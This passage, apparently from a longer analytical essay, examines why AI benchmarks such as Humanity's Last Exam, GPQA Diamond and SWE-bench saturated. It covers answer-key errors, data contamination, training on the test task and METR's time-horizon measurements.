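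The disagreement rate depends on how auditors count disagreements. Phan and colleagues had several experts review each question and let its contributor respond. In a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, they found a disagreement rate of about 18%, which would have risen to about 25% if they had counted every question on which at least one expert dissented. They ran this check after the research organization FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

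As in the earlier example of 1,000 filtered questions, a low initial error rate is enough to produce such figures. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of these passed the screening, they would make up about 15% of the 13,000 questions that passed. That share would stay the same in the final benchmark if the later reviews removed good and bad questions at the same rate. A benchmark that keeps only the questions models fail therefore needs far more careful checking than one that keeps every question.

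### Scores on the corrected questions

Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 as correct, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written solution, which has no effect on scoring, so the exam is less faulty than a reader might infer from these numbers. To measure how the revisions affected scores, the team compared models on the text-only questions whose wording or official answer had changed.

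| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on the whole exam and 29.9 on the revised questions. The ratio of these gains implies that the revised questions make up about 26% of the text-only exam, as in the earlier table. Someone who compared the original and corrected scores without noticing that the exam versions differed would mistake the 7.8-point gain for an improvement in the model.

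The 30-point gain is probably somewhat inflated. Zhai and colleagues used several models to find suspicious questions, so they were more likely to flag questions where models disagreed with the official answer. They also had models propose corrections. Both steps tend to favor the models' answers. However, human experts made the final decisions, and the physicists who found errors in 16 of 99 answers reviewed those questions manually.

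The wrong answers also help test for memorization. A model that had memorized the public answer key would reproduce its mistakes. Yet on the revised questions, the seven models in the comparison matched the original answers only 8% to 20% of the time, and some of those answers were right because only the wording had been faulty. Memorization therefore can't explain most of Gemini 3 Pro's 40.4%. Developers may still have trained their models on similar questions, which this test would not detect. Comparing scores on the public and private questions would test for memorization more directly, but the official leaderboard doesn't report private scores.

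### A lower start and a lower ceiling

With 15% of the official answers wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 85%. Zhai and colleagues' results suggest a similar limit. On the revised questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score before the corrections was about 39% of its score afterward. If a perfect model's score on those questions were reduced in the same proportion, it would score about 84% on the original exam. The same calculation with GPT-5.2 gives 81%.

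Measured against the exam's practical ceiling, a score of 55% is about two-thirds of the way to the top rather than just over half. The 80% rule also works poorly here, because a model could reach that ceiling and barely count as having saturated the exam.

The effect on the starting score is harder to see. Questions with right answers had to be hard enough that up to six models failed them, but an easy question could pass the screening if its listed answer was wrong, because models that solved it would be marked wrong. Grok 4.1 Fast, the weakest model in Zhai and colleagues' comparison, solved 43% of the revised questions once they were corrected, but its overall scores imply only about 24% on the rest of the exam. This suggests that many of the faulty questions were fairly easy, although the models' role in the corrections may explain part of the difference.

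If 15% of the answers were wrong in January 2025, and o1 had answered 40% of those questions correctly, a correct answer key would have added 6 points to its score of 8.0%. This calculation is only illustrative, because nobody has published o1's score on the corrected exam. But errors in the answer key could make a very low starting score much lower than it should be.

The organizers maintain an updated version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, which they describe as a successor for when frontier models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. Its September 2026 update corrected errors and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Corrections should raise scores and harder questions should lower them, so results on the two versions should not be plotted on the same curve. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original among its legacy tests and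 uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond instead.

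## GPQA and SWE-bench: difficulty not set by model failures

GPQA and SWE-bench came out in late 2023, and their builders did not use a model to filter them. Scores on both still started low and then rose quickly. GPQA selected science questions by how people answered them, and SWE-bench used software problems that programmers had reported and fixed. The best models now score above 95% on the hardest part of GPQA, compared with less than 60% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

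### Questions that experts solve and outsiders don't

GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists wrote the questions, and people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

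Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. This selection didn't use model answers, so GPT-4's starting score of 39% on Diamond isn't artificially low, as the score of a model used to filter questions is. GPT-4 should have scored about the same on a second run.

GPQA's builders chose questions without looking at any model's mistakes, but their selection still favored questions that are hard for models. If a capable person can't answer a question after half an hour online, the answer probably isn't stated plainly on the web, and language models learn largely from web text.

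Choosing questions by people's answers distorts people's scores rather than models'. The experts who checked the Diamond questions got all of them right because only questions they answered correctly were included. The human scores of 65% and 34% shown beside the models' results on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* come from the full set of 448 questions, so they don't show how people would do on Diamond.

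Requiring experts to agree also helps remove questions with wrong official answers, which filters based on model failures tend to keep. Experts who solve such a question independently will usually disagree with the official answer, and Diamond then leaves the question out. The best model now misses only about seven of the 198 questions, so few official answers can be wrong unless models have memorized the wrong ones.

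### GPQA Diamond from 2023 to 2026

The table's scores for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 come from a glossary on the website AI-Radar. The scores for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from *GPQA Diamond* by There's AI For That, and Artificial Analysis measured the last score in the table.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 53.6% |
| 2024 | o1 | 77.3% |
| 2025 | o3 | 87.7% |
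| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 85.7% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

By the 80% rule, GPQA Diamond saturated in 2025, at most 21 months after its release. That is much slower than HellaSwag, which took 67 days, but faster than Humanity's Last Exam, which has not saturated after almost two years. Scores can evidently rise fast even on a benchmark whose questions were not selected with a filter model.

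Developers don't seem to have exaggerated these scores. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI got 84.5% in its own run, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch found no significant difference for any of the top models it checked, so developers are unlikely to have inflated their scores by, for example, reporting the majority answer from many attempts. They could still have trained their models for this kind of question.

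The rise in GPQA scores also fits the general progress of models. On the common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 is 1.05 units more capable than GPT-4. At the usual pace of 0.55 units a year, that gain should take 23 months, close to the 21 months between the releases of GPQA and GPT-5. After a correction for guessing, the two models' scores imply a difficulty slope of about 2.8, which is between the slopes for WeirdML (2) and ARC-AGI (5).

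GPQA Diamond is one of the benchmarks used to build the scale, so this isn't an independent test. A release effect could also have made the slope look steeper than the questions alone would. But a slope of 2.8 is ordinary, and the curve can be explained without a release effect.

### Real bugs with tests attached

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from the public records of 12 popular Python projects. Users of these projects report a bug or request a feature in an "issue", and a programmer submits a code change, called a pull request, to resolve it. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the change, and has to write its own code change. The project's tests then check whether it works.

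The builders selected the tasks in three steps:

1. They collected 93,139 pull requests.
2. They kept the 11,407 that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that added or changed tests.
3. They ran the tests before and after the programmer's fix. They dropped a task if the code didn't install or if no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests used functions that the fix itself had introduced, because nobody could guess the names.

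That left 2,294 tasks. All of these rules concern the code and its tests, so no model's failures decided which tasks stayed.

SWE-bench's builders still wanted tasks that were challenging enough to stump existing models, and they contrast theirs with older coding tests whose problems take only a few lines to solve. The average SWE-bench project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average fix changes 33 of them. Ofir Press, one of the builders, advises others to aim for low launch scores. The builders got a low launch score for SWE-bench through the type of task they chose, without deleting tasks that models could solve.

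### A starting score of 2%

When SWE-bench launched, Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo later resolved 1.31% in the same setup. The models had to write each fix in one attempt, without running code or looking through the project. A simple search program chose files for them by matching words in the issue, and at one of the length limits tested, it found none of the relevant files in almost half of the tasks.

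Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of the tasks when it received the right files, and 5.9% when most of the irrelevant code in those files was removed. The same model could therefore have started at 2% or 6% on the same tasks. This shows how much the setup held the score down, although 5.9% isn't a fair estimate of what the model could do in practice, since a programmer doesn't know in advance which lines need changing. Jimenez and colleagues called their methods simple baselines and encouraged others to try agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps.

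Others did much better once they had built scaffolds, software that guides a model through steps such as finding the right files and editing them. The scores since then cover two versions of the benchmark:

| Date | Version | Model or record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | original | Claude 2, one attempt | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | original | GPT-4o with a scaffold | 16% |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o with a scaffold | 33.2% |
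| August 2025 | Verified | best score | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Verified | best score | 80.9% |

Most of the first increase, from GPT-4 Turbo's 1.3% to 16%, probably came from the scaffolds rather than from better models. On the common scale, GPT-4o is only 0.17 units above the original GPT-4. Even with a slope of 5, a gain of that size would raise 1.3% to only about 3%.

These scaffolds are among the better candidates for a release effect. SWE-bench gave people a reason to build software for fixing real bugs and a way to compare the results, and its builders had asked for such software. But coding assistants were already commercial products, and companies might have built similar scaffolds at the same time without a public benchmark.

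OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of SWE-bench tasks that people had checked. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI removed those with vague descriptions or tests that could reject a correct fix. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the 500 remaining tasks, up from 16% on the original benchmark, because the tasks had changed and not because of any progress in the model. If someone drew one line from the original benchmark's 1.96% to the 80.9% on Verified, about 17 of its 79 points would come from replacing the tasks.

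On Verified alone, the best score rose from 33.2% to 80.9% in at most 18 months. At the usual pace, that should take 9 months with a slope of 5 and 23 months with a slope of 2. As with GPQA, ordinary progress can explain the rise, but the range is too wide to rule out a moderate release effect.

### Training models to fix bugs

Developers could easily train models for SWE-bench from the start, because Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 training examples from 37 other Python projects along with the benchmark. They used these examples to fine-tune two versions of the open model CodeLlama, but each resolved only 0.70% of the tasks. The models had been trained with the right files and performed poorly when the search program supplied the wrong ones.

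Other researchers later trained models for the same kind of work. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) describes training meant to make small language models better at resolving issues, and uses SWE-bench Verified for all its experiments on that skill. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a model trained on 1,535 command-line tasks for agents. The researchers compared every task with 3,251 items from existing benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and looked for copied passages, near duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can catch leaked test items, but a model whose training data passes it may still have been trained extensively on the type of task the benchmark contains.

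Large developers had a motive to target SWE-bench Verified and the material to do it. OpenAI writes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark became a standard part of frontier model releases, and that many developers train on the open-source projects its tasks come from.

Training of this kind may also make models better at fixing real bugs. If SWE-bench led developers to start this training sooner or do more of it, it sped up progress in coding. But programmers pay for models that write good code, so developers had a strong reason to train for it anyway. None of these sources includes an estimate of how much less of this training developers would have done without the benchmark.

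### Claude's higher scores on SWE-bench Verified

Claude models score higher on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicts, and lower on the image benchmark GeoBench. Google's Gemini models show the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues call this "weak evidence" that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

Such specialization can exist without a release effect. Anthropic may focus on code because its customers want it, in which case Claude would be just as good at coding if SWE-bench had never been released. Some of Claude's lead may also come from differences in scaffolds, because many scores in the dataset come from outside sources that didn't all use the same one.

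Comparing developers wouldn't reliably reveal an effect of SWE-bench's release, because the benchmark was public and every developer could respond to it. If they had all improved equally, no model would stand out. A Claude lead that first appeared after October 2023 would be better evidence. A matching lead on unpublished coding tests would point to a real strength in coding, while a lead on SWE-bench alone would point to targeting of the benchmark.

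### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much of newer models' benchmark performance comes from practice on the type of task being tested. They call this practice "training on the test task" and consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the actual test questions.

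Some developers have openly described doing this. The Qwen and Olmo 1.7 teams reported adding instruction examples to their pretraining data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their training data mixtures partly by testing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores.

The study compared 56 open models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. It split them at November 2023, around the time when such practices began to appear in developers' reports. The main tests were the academic test MMLU and the math test GSM8K. Models with more pretraining usually score higher, so the researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

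*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

*A* is the model's accuracy, *C* is the compute used to pretrain it, and *r* is the score from guessing. Scores start to rise above chance at *c*, and α sets how fast they rise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same pretraining compute.

The newer models' lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the gaps nearly disappeared.

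| Benchmark | Gap before the extra training | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| GPQA | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |

The last three rows are a harder test of the method because the researchers reused the multiple-choice training without adapting it to these benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap shrank to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

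Giving copies of the older models the extra training reproduced the effect. The copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the originals, and training both groups further removed this lead. So practice on the task can create gaps as large as those between older and newer models.

The study is strong evidence for targeting, but it doesn't measure the effect of releasing a benchmark. MMLU and GSM8K had been public for two years or more by November 2023, and the study doesn't compare this with what would have happened had they stayed private. It also compares models at equal computing power, so it leaves out gains from using more. All the models were fairly small and older than today's reasoning models, and none scored much above 35% on GPQA. The small GPQA gap is therefore weak evidence of how frontier models got from 39% to 96% on Diamond.

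### Ability, test-taking and leaked answers

A higher score can come from a better grasp of the subject, from skill at a type of test, or from having seen the answers. Researchers can often tell these apart by changing either the questions or the format and testing the model again:

| What the model gained | New questions, same format | Same questions, new format |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in the subject | still better | still better |
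| Skill at the type of test | still better | no better |
| Knowledge of leaked answers | no better | still better |

HellaSwag normally scores a model on the ending to which it assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models were no better than older ones in this format, but led by 11 points when the researchers listed the endings and asked the model to pick one. On MMLU, which normally lists the options, removing the list cut the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than 1.

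The lead on MMLU therefore seems to come mostly from skill at multiple-choice questions. Leaked answers and greater knowledge are poor explanations, because a model that had memorized HellaSwag's endings or knew more should also do better when the options are hidden.

The result on GSM8K is less clear because its problems have no answer options. Training on 600,000 math problems probably teaches a model some math. The older models may have caught up by learning math that the newer ones already knew, in which case the original 19-point lead was real. Because the models scored equally after equal training, practice can account for the lead, but it is unclear whether the practice taught math or only the style of the test.

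Release dates are another way to look for leaks. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared models' scores on datasets from before and after 2021 and marked the cases where a model could have seen the dataset in training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues summarize such work as showing that models often do better on datasets that were already public when the models were trained. However, easier older datasets could produce the same pattern, and dates alone can't separate leaked answers from practice on similar tasks.

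SWE-bench also checked at launch whether leaked tasks had raised scores. It gave models the files that needed editing and compared their results on issues from before 2023 with their results on later issues, which they were less likely to have seen. Claude 2 resolved 4.9% of the earlier issues and 4.2% of the later ones. GPT-4 resolved 2.0% of the earlier issues and none of the later ones, but it was tested on only a quarter of the tasks. Leaks therefore contributed little to most of the starting scores, which were close to zero.

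### OpenAI's case against its own benchmark

By February 2026, leaks had become a serious problem. OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that other developers do the same. It had used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of each task, over up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description in some cases. Gemini reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID.

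Remembering a fix can help a model pass a test it would otherwise fail. In one task, the tests require a new parameter, edit_only, that isn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI counted 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though they should have been almost impossible. These tasks make up 6% of the benchmark, so leaks may have added up to 6 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score.

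OpenAI concludes that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it was in a model's training data. The evidence supports this better for the last 6 points of the rise from 33.2% to 80.9% than for the whole rise. OpenAI doesn't report what share of tasks each model had memorized, and a model may have memorized fixes that it could have produced anyway.

OpenAI's other reason was that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. It had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests depended on details that the description never mentioned. One required a function named get_annotation, although a correct fix could use any name. Jimenez and colleagues had a rule to exclude such tasks, but it missed this one. Other tests checked for features unrelated to the issue.

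These faulty tasks are about 16% of the 500, so a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which cut the gap to that 84% ceiling from about 9 points to 3. OpenAI calls this progress slow because the score rose so little, but it isn't slow relative to the ceiling.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark as flawed. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the tasks. It substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a jump in its results around that date could come from the new scaffold instead of a better model.

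OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its probes found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. A harder version of SWE-bench Verified made from the 138 tasks that were difficult for o3 would have had a low starting score, but more than half of its tasks would have been faulty.

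## Comparing the cases and the studies of many benchmarks

The table below compares the benchmarks covered so far. The sixth column lists the source of the largest known gain, and the last column shows whether that source was available before the benchmark came out.

| Benchmark | How its builders set the difficulty | Filter model | Starting score | Later score and time taken | Main jump | Available before release? |
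|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Picked wrong endings that fooled a model | Four shallow networks | 59.2% | 86.3% in 8 weeks | BERT | No |
| HellaSwag | Picked wrong endings that fooled a model | BERT-Large | 47.3% | 85.2% in 67 days | RoBERTa | No |
| Adversarial NLI, Round 3 | Had people write statements until a model failed | RoBERTa | 48.3% | 74.7% in 27 months | ST-MoE-32B | No |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Kept tasks on which models trailed people | Earlier models answering directly | Below the average rater on all 23 tasks | Above the average rater on 17 tasks at release | Codex with step-by-step prompting | Yes |
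| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Revised tasks until two models scored below 70% | Two Gemini models | 54.2% | 74.4% in 13 months | Gemma 4 31B | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Rejected questions that models solved | Four to six leading models | 8.0% | 56.8% in under 15 months | Gemini 3 Pro | No |
| GPQA Diamond | Kept questions that experts solved and outsiders missed | None | 39% | 85.7% in 21 months | o1 | No |
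| SWE-bench | Used real bugs with tests | None | 1.96% | 16% in 10 months | New scaffolds | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kept SWE-bench tasks that engineers approved | None | 33.2% | 80.9% in at most 18 months | No single model | No |

BIG-Bench Hard is the only case in which the main jump came from a model that certainly existed before the benchmark. This is weak evidence for a release effect in the other cases, because developers do much of the work on a model before they announce it. On SWAG and Humanity's Last Exam, models trained before each benchmark's release could also beat the official starting score.

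The times in the table are hard to compare because a rise from 8% to 57% and a rise from 59% to 86% cover different parts of the S-curve. Converting the scores to logits, after correcting the multiple-choice scores for guessing, puts them on one scale. BIG-Bench Hard is left out below because its entries are counts of tasks.

| Benchmark | Filtered or written against models? | Logit gain per year after release |
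|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | yes | 12.3 |
| SWAG | yes | 10.9 |
| SWE-bench | no | 2.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | yes | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | no | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | no | at least 1.4 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | yes | 0.8 |
| Adversarial NLI, Round 3 | yes | 0.8 |

The benchmarks filtered against models are at both ends of this list, with the unfiltered ones in between, so filtering alone doesn't make a benchmark saturate fast. If difficulty slopes are between 2 and 5 and there is no release effect, ordinary progress would produce rates of about 0.8 to 2.1 a year at the older pace of 0.42 capability units a year, and 1.1 to 2.8 at the newer pace of 0.55. Every benchmark except SWAG and HellaSwag falls within those ranges.

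The rates for SWAG and HellaSwag look exceptional mainly because they are measured from each benchmark's release, which came after the earlier model had appeared. The HellaSwag rate falls from 12.3 to 2.5 a year when measured from BERT's appearance to RoBERTa's, using single models. The SWAG rate from GPT to BERT is 1.9 a year. Each of these figures depends on one pair of models. A release effect could still be part of any rate in the list if the benchmark's slope is shallow, but it isn't needed to explain the speed of any case.

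### A chart that starts every benchmark at the same point

Many people know fast saturation from a single chart, which *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) used to argue that benchmarks should change as models improve. Each benchmark has a line that rises toward human performance, and the newer lines are much steeper than the older ones. Scientists and publications have since used the chart as a quick demonstration of accelerating progress, according to Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update by some of the same researchers. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* has a version with results from 1998 to 2023.

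To fit many benchmarks on one chart, the researchers rescaled every score:

rescaled score = (*X* − *H*) / |*S* − *H*|

*X* is a model's score, *H* is the human score, and *S* is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a model matches the human score. Our World in Data multiplies these values by 100.

This hides how near the ceiling a benchmark began. SWAG isn't on the chart, but it illustrates the problem. With its official start of 59.2% and a human score of 88%, BERT's 86.3% would be plotted at −0.06. If SWAG's builders had included GPT, the start would have been 78.0% and BERT's score would be plotted at −0.17. Both lines would climb from −1 to nearly 0 within weeks and look almost the same, although one would represent a gain of 27 points and the other a gain of 8.

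The chart also depends on the human scores, and SWAG's could easily be off by six points. BERT would be at −0.22 if the human score were 94%, and at +0.19, well above people, if it were 82%. The chart has no error bars to show this uncertainty.

On this scale, a viewer can't tell whether a benchmark's starting score was low because the ability was rare in machines or because the builders had removed what machines could already do. The twelve benchmarks in Our World in Data's version include HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard, whose builders chose material that models did poorly on, alongside MNIST's handwritten digits and the Switchboard speech recordings.

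BIG-Bench Hard also shows that the choice of *S* and *H* isn't always obvious. In 2023, Contextual AI named it as the only newer benchmark on which models still lagged behind humans, even though Codex had already beaten the average human rater on most of its tasks. Contextual AI's chart presumably used a higher human standard or a different set of model scores, and either choice changes the plotted line.

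The steepness of the lines also depends on how researchers test the models. Contextual AI observes that the lines became slightly less steep after GPT-3, when researchers began testing models with few or no worked examples instead of fine-tuning them on each benchmark. This change in testing affected the lines without changing how much a benchmark's release encouraged research.

Kiela and colleagues believe in something like a release effect. The "guiding hypothesis" of their testing platform, Dynabench, is that collecting new items against current models can make progress even faster. Their chart can't be used to test this, because it has no line for an unmeasured ability. But it shows that models overtook people sooner on newer benchmarks, which is a good reason to replace benchmarks more often.

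### Surveys of many benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiles results for 3,765 language and vision benchmarks. Only about half had results from three or more dates. Among the 1,079 score histories long enough to sort by shape, 460 grew steadily, 378 soon flattened, and 241 stayed flat before a sudden burst. The researchers suggest that a burst may mark a late breakthrough, but steady progress along an S-curve also looks flat at first and then steep.

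Their map of progress has a similar limitation to Kiela and colleagues' chart. It divides each gain by the difference between a benchmark's first and last record, so a rise from 90% to 92% looks as complete as one from 10% to 90%. In language tasks, large gains clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, the years of BERT and RoBERTa. If general models caused that cluster, as the researchers' interpretation suggests, the dates of individual benchmarks explain little of it.

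Akhtar and colleagues studied fewer benchmarks in more detail. For each of their 60 text benchmarks, they calculated a saturation index from the five highest scores:

1. They estimate how much the gap between the first and fifth scores could vary by chance. With *s*₁ and *s*₅ as the two scores and *n* as the number of questions, this standard error is SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*).
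2. They divide the actual gap by it: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
3. The index is exp(−*R*²). It is 1 if the five models tie and falls toward 0 as they spread out.

The study counts an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reach that level, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

The exact count depends on a choice in the first step. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n*, rather than by *n* as in an ordinary standard error, to keep a few huge datasets from dominating the results. Switching to *n* leaves the ranking of benchmarks largely the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation level, out of the study's five.

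Older benchmarks are only slightly more likely to be saturated. Of those released in the past 24 months, 42.9% are saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months, and the trend is not statistically significant. If 43% of benchmarks saturated within two years and the rest kept saturating at the same rate, about 75% would be saturated after five years, rather than the 54.5% observed.

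Newer benchmarks may really saturate faster, but this pattern could also arise in other ways. Benchmarks that were only slightly too hard for the best models at release would saturate early, while those with a wide range of difficulty would take longer, so the saturation rate would fall with age even if nothing had changed over the years. The sample may also leave out many benchmarks that saturated long ago, because Akhtar and colleagues required candidates found in developers' reports to appear at least five times in reports from 2022 to 2025, and developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once every model passes it.

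The study could have tested the role of difficulty, because it recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper. But the listed predictors in its regression include neither that score nor adversarial filtering. The listed predictors are age, number of questions, popularity, public or private access, answer format, use of templates, language, how people or programs created the questions, and known quality problems. Age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the result, because the formula for the index also includes that number.

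Benchmarks that appeared more often in developers' reports were no more saturated than others, after adjusting for age (a correlation of 0.05). If targeting by developers were the main cause of saturation, we would expect a clearer link. However, the index measures how close the top models are to one another today, not how fast they got there.

### Why BIG-Bench Hard counts as unsaturated

Akhtar and colleagues list BIG-Bench Hard among the benchmarks that have resisted saturation, and suggest that expert curation and adversarial design may help. By the 80% rule, however, BIG-Bench Hard saturated within 14 months. The two results differ because of the index Akhtar and colleagues use to measure saturation.

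BIG-Bench Hard has 6,511 questions, which the formula treats as about 81. With a top score of 93.1%, a gap of 2.6 points between the first and fifth models is enough to keep the index below 0.7. A leaderboard that mixes strong and weaker models will easily have such a gap, however close the top model is to a perfect score.

The index also has no separate measure of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far instead, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 even though its top score is about 79%. The researchers call this stagnation rather than a solved task. For GPQA Diamond, they list five scores from 82.9% to 87.7%, which give an index of about 0.8. The best model has since reached 96.3%.

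This kind of index is useful for choosing a test for today's models. It is a poor measure of how long a benchmark lasted, and BIG-Bench Hard's low value doesn't show that selecting tasks against models makes a benchmark durable. To study whether it does, researchers could take the same 60 benchmarks, measure how long after release scores reached a fixed share of the usable range, and include the starting score and the type of filtering as predictors. The sample includes HellaSwag, Adversarial NLI, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

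### Difficulty measured in human time

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress with tasks that vary widely in difficulty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) object that benchmarks are "often adversarially selected for tasks that current models struggle with", and give HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples. They are mainly concerned that such selection biases comparisons with people, because a test made of tasks that models fail makes models look worse, relative to people, than they generally are.

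Their original suite has 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take skilled people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. The builders wrote the 66 shortest tasks without running any model on them. They started with 71 and dropped five that more than one person had failed. For most of the longer tasks, the builders aimed for realistic work rather than maximum difficulty. Their knowledge of models still influenced the choice of tasks somewhat, because they mostly avoided tasks with images, which models handle less well than text.

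The researchers timed people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. They then fitted this formula to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. Across the models in between, it doubled about every seven months.

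A suite like this has no single starting score from which to measure a new model's gain. It also includes results for older models, which a filtered benchmark usually lacks, so the trend before publication can serve as a baseline for later progress. When the paper appeared in March 2025, that trend already covered six years of models.

Growth after publication was faster than that baseline. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports about a sixfold increase in nine months. Doubling every seven months would have given a factor of 2.4, and doubling every 143 days, the faster pace of the 2024 models, would have given 3.8. This difference is weak evidence of a release effect, because METR keeps most of its tasks private, so developers couldn't easily train on them, and coding agents were improving on many other tests at the same time.

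The sixfold figure is also imprecise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the upper bound for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 4.4 times the central estimate on the original suite, which had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR raised that number to 31, out of 228 tasks in all, and the upper bound fell to 2.3 times the estimate. People had been timed on only five of those 31 tasks.

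Difficulty labels can affect the apparent speed of progress as much as the models do. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on their own tasks. They suspect the benchmark's time estimates caused the difference. Engineers had estimated how long each fix would take someone familiar with the code, and for the easiest tasks their estimates were much shorter than the times METR's contractors took. Weaker models, which solve mostly easy tasks, therefore got horizons that were too short, which made progress to stronger models look faster.

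A wide range of difficulty delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Results for the strongest models then depend more on how analysts fit the curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

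### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

Plotting time horizons on a logarithmic scale makes every doubling look like the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether doublings are equal, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that could bend but never fall.

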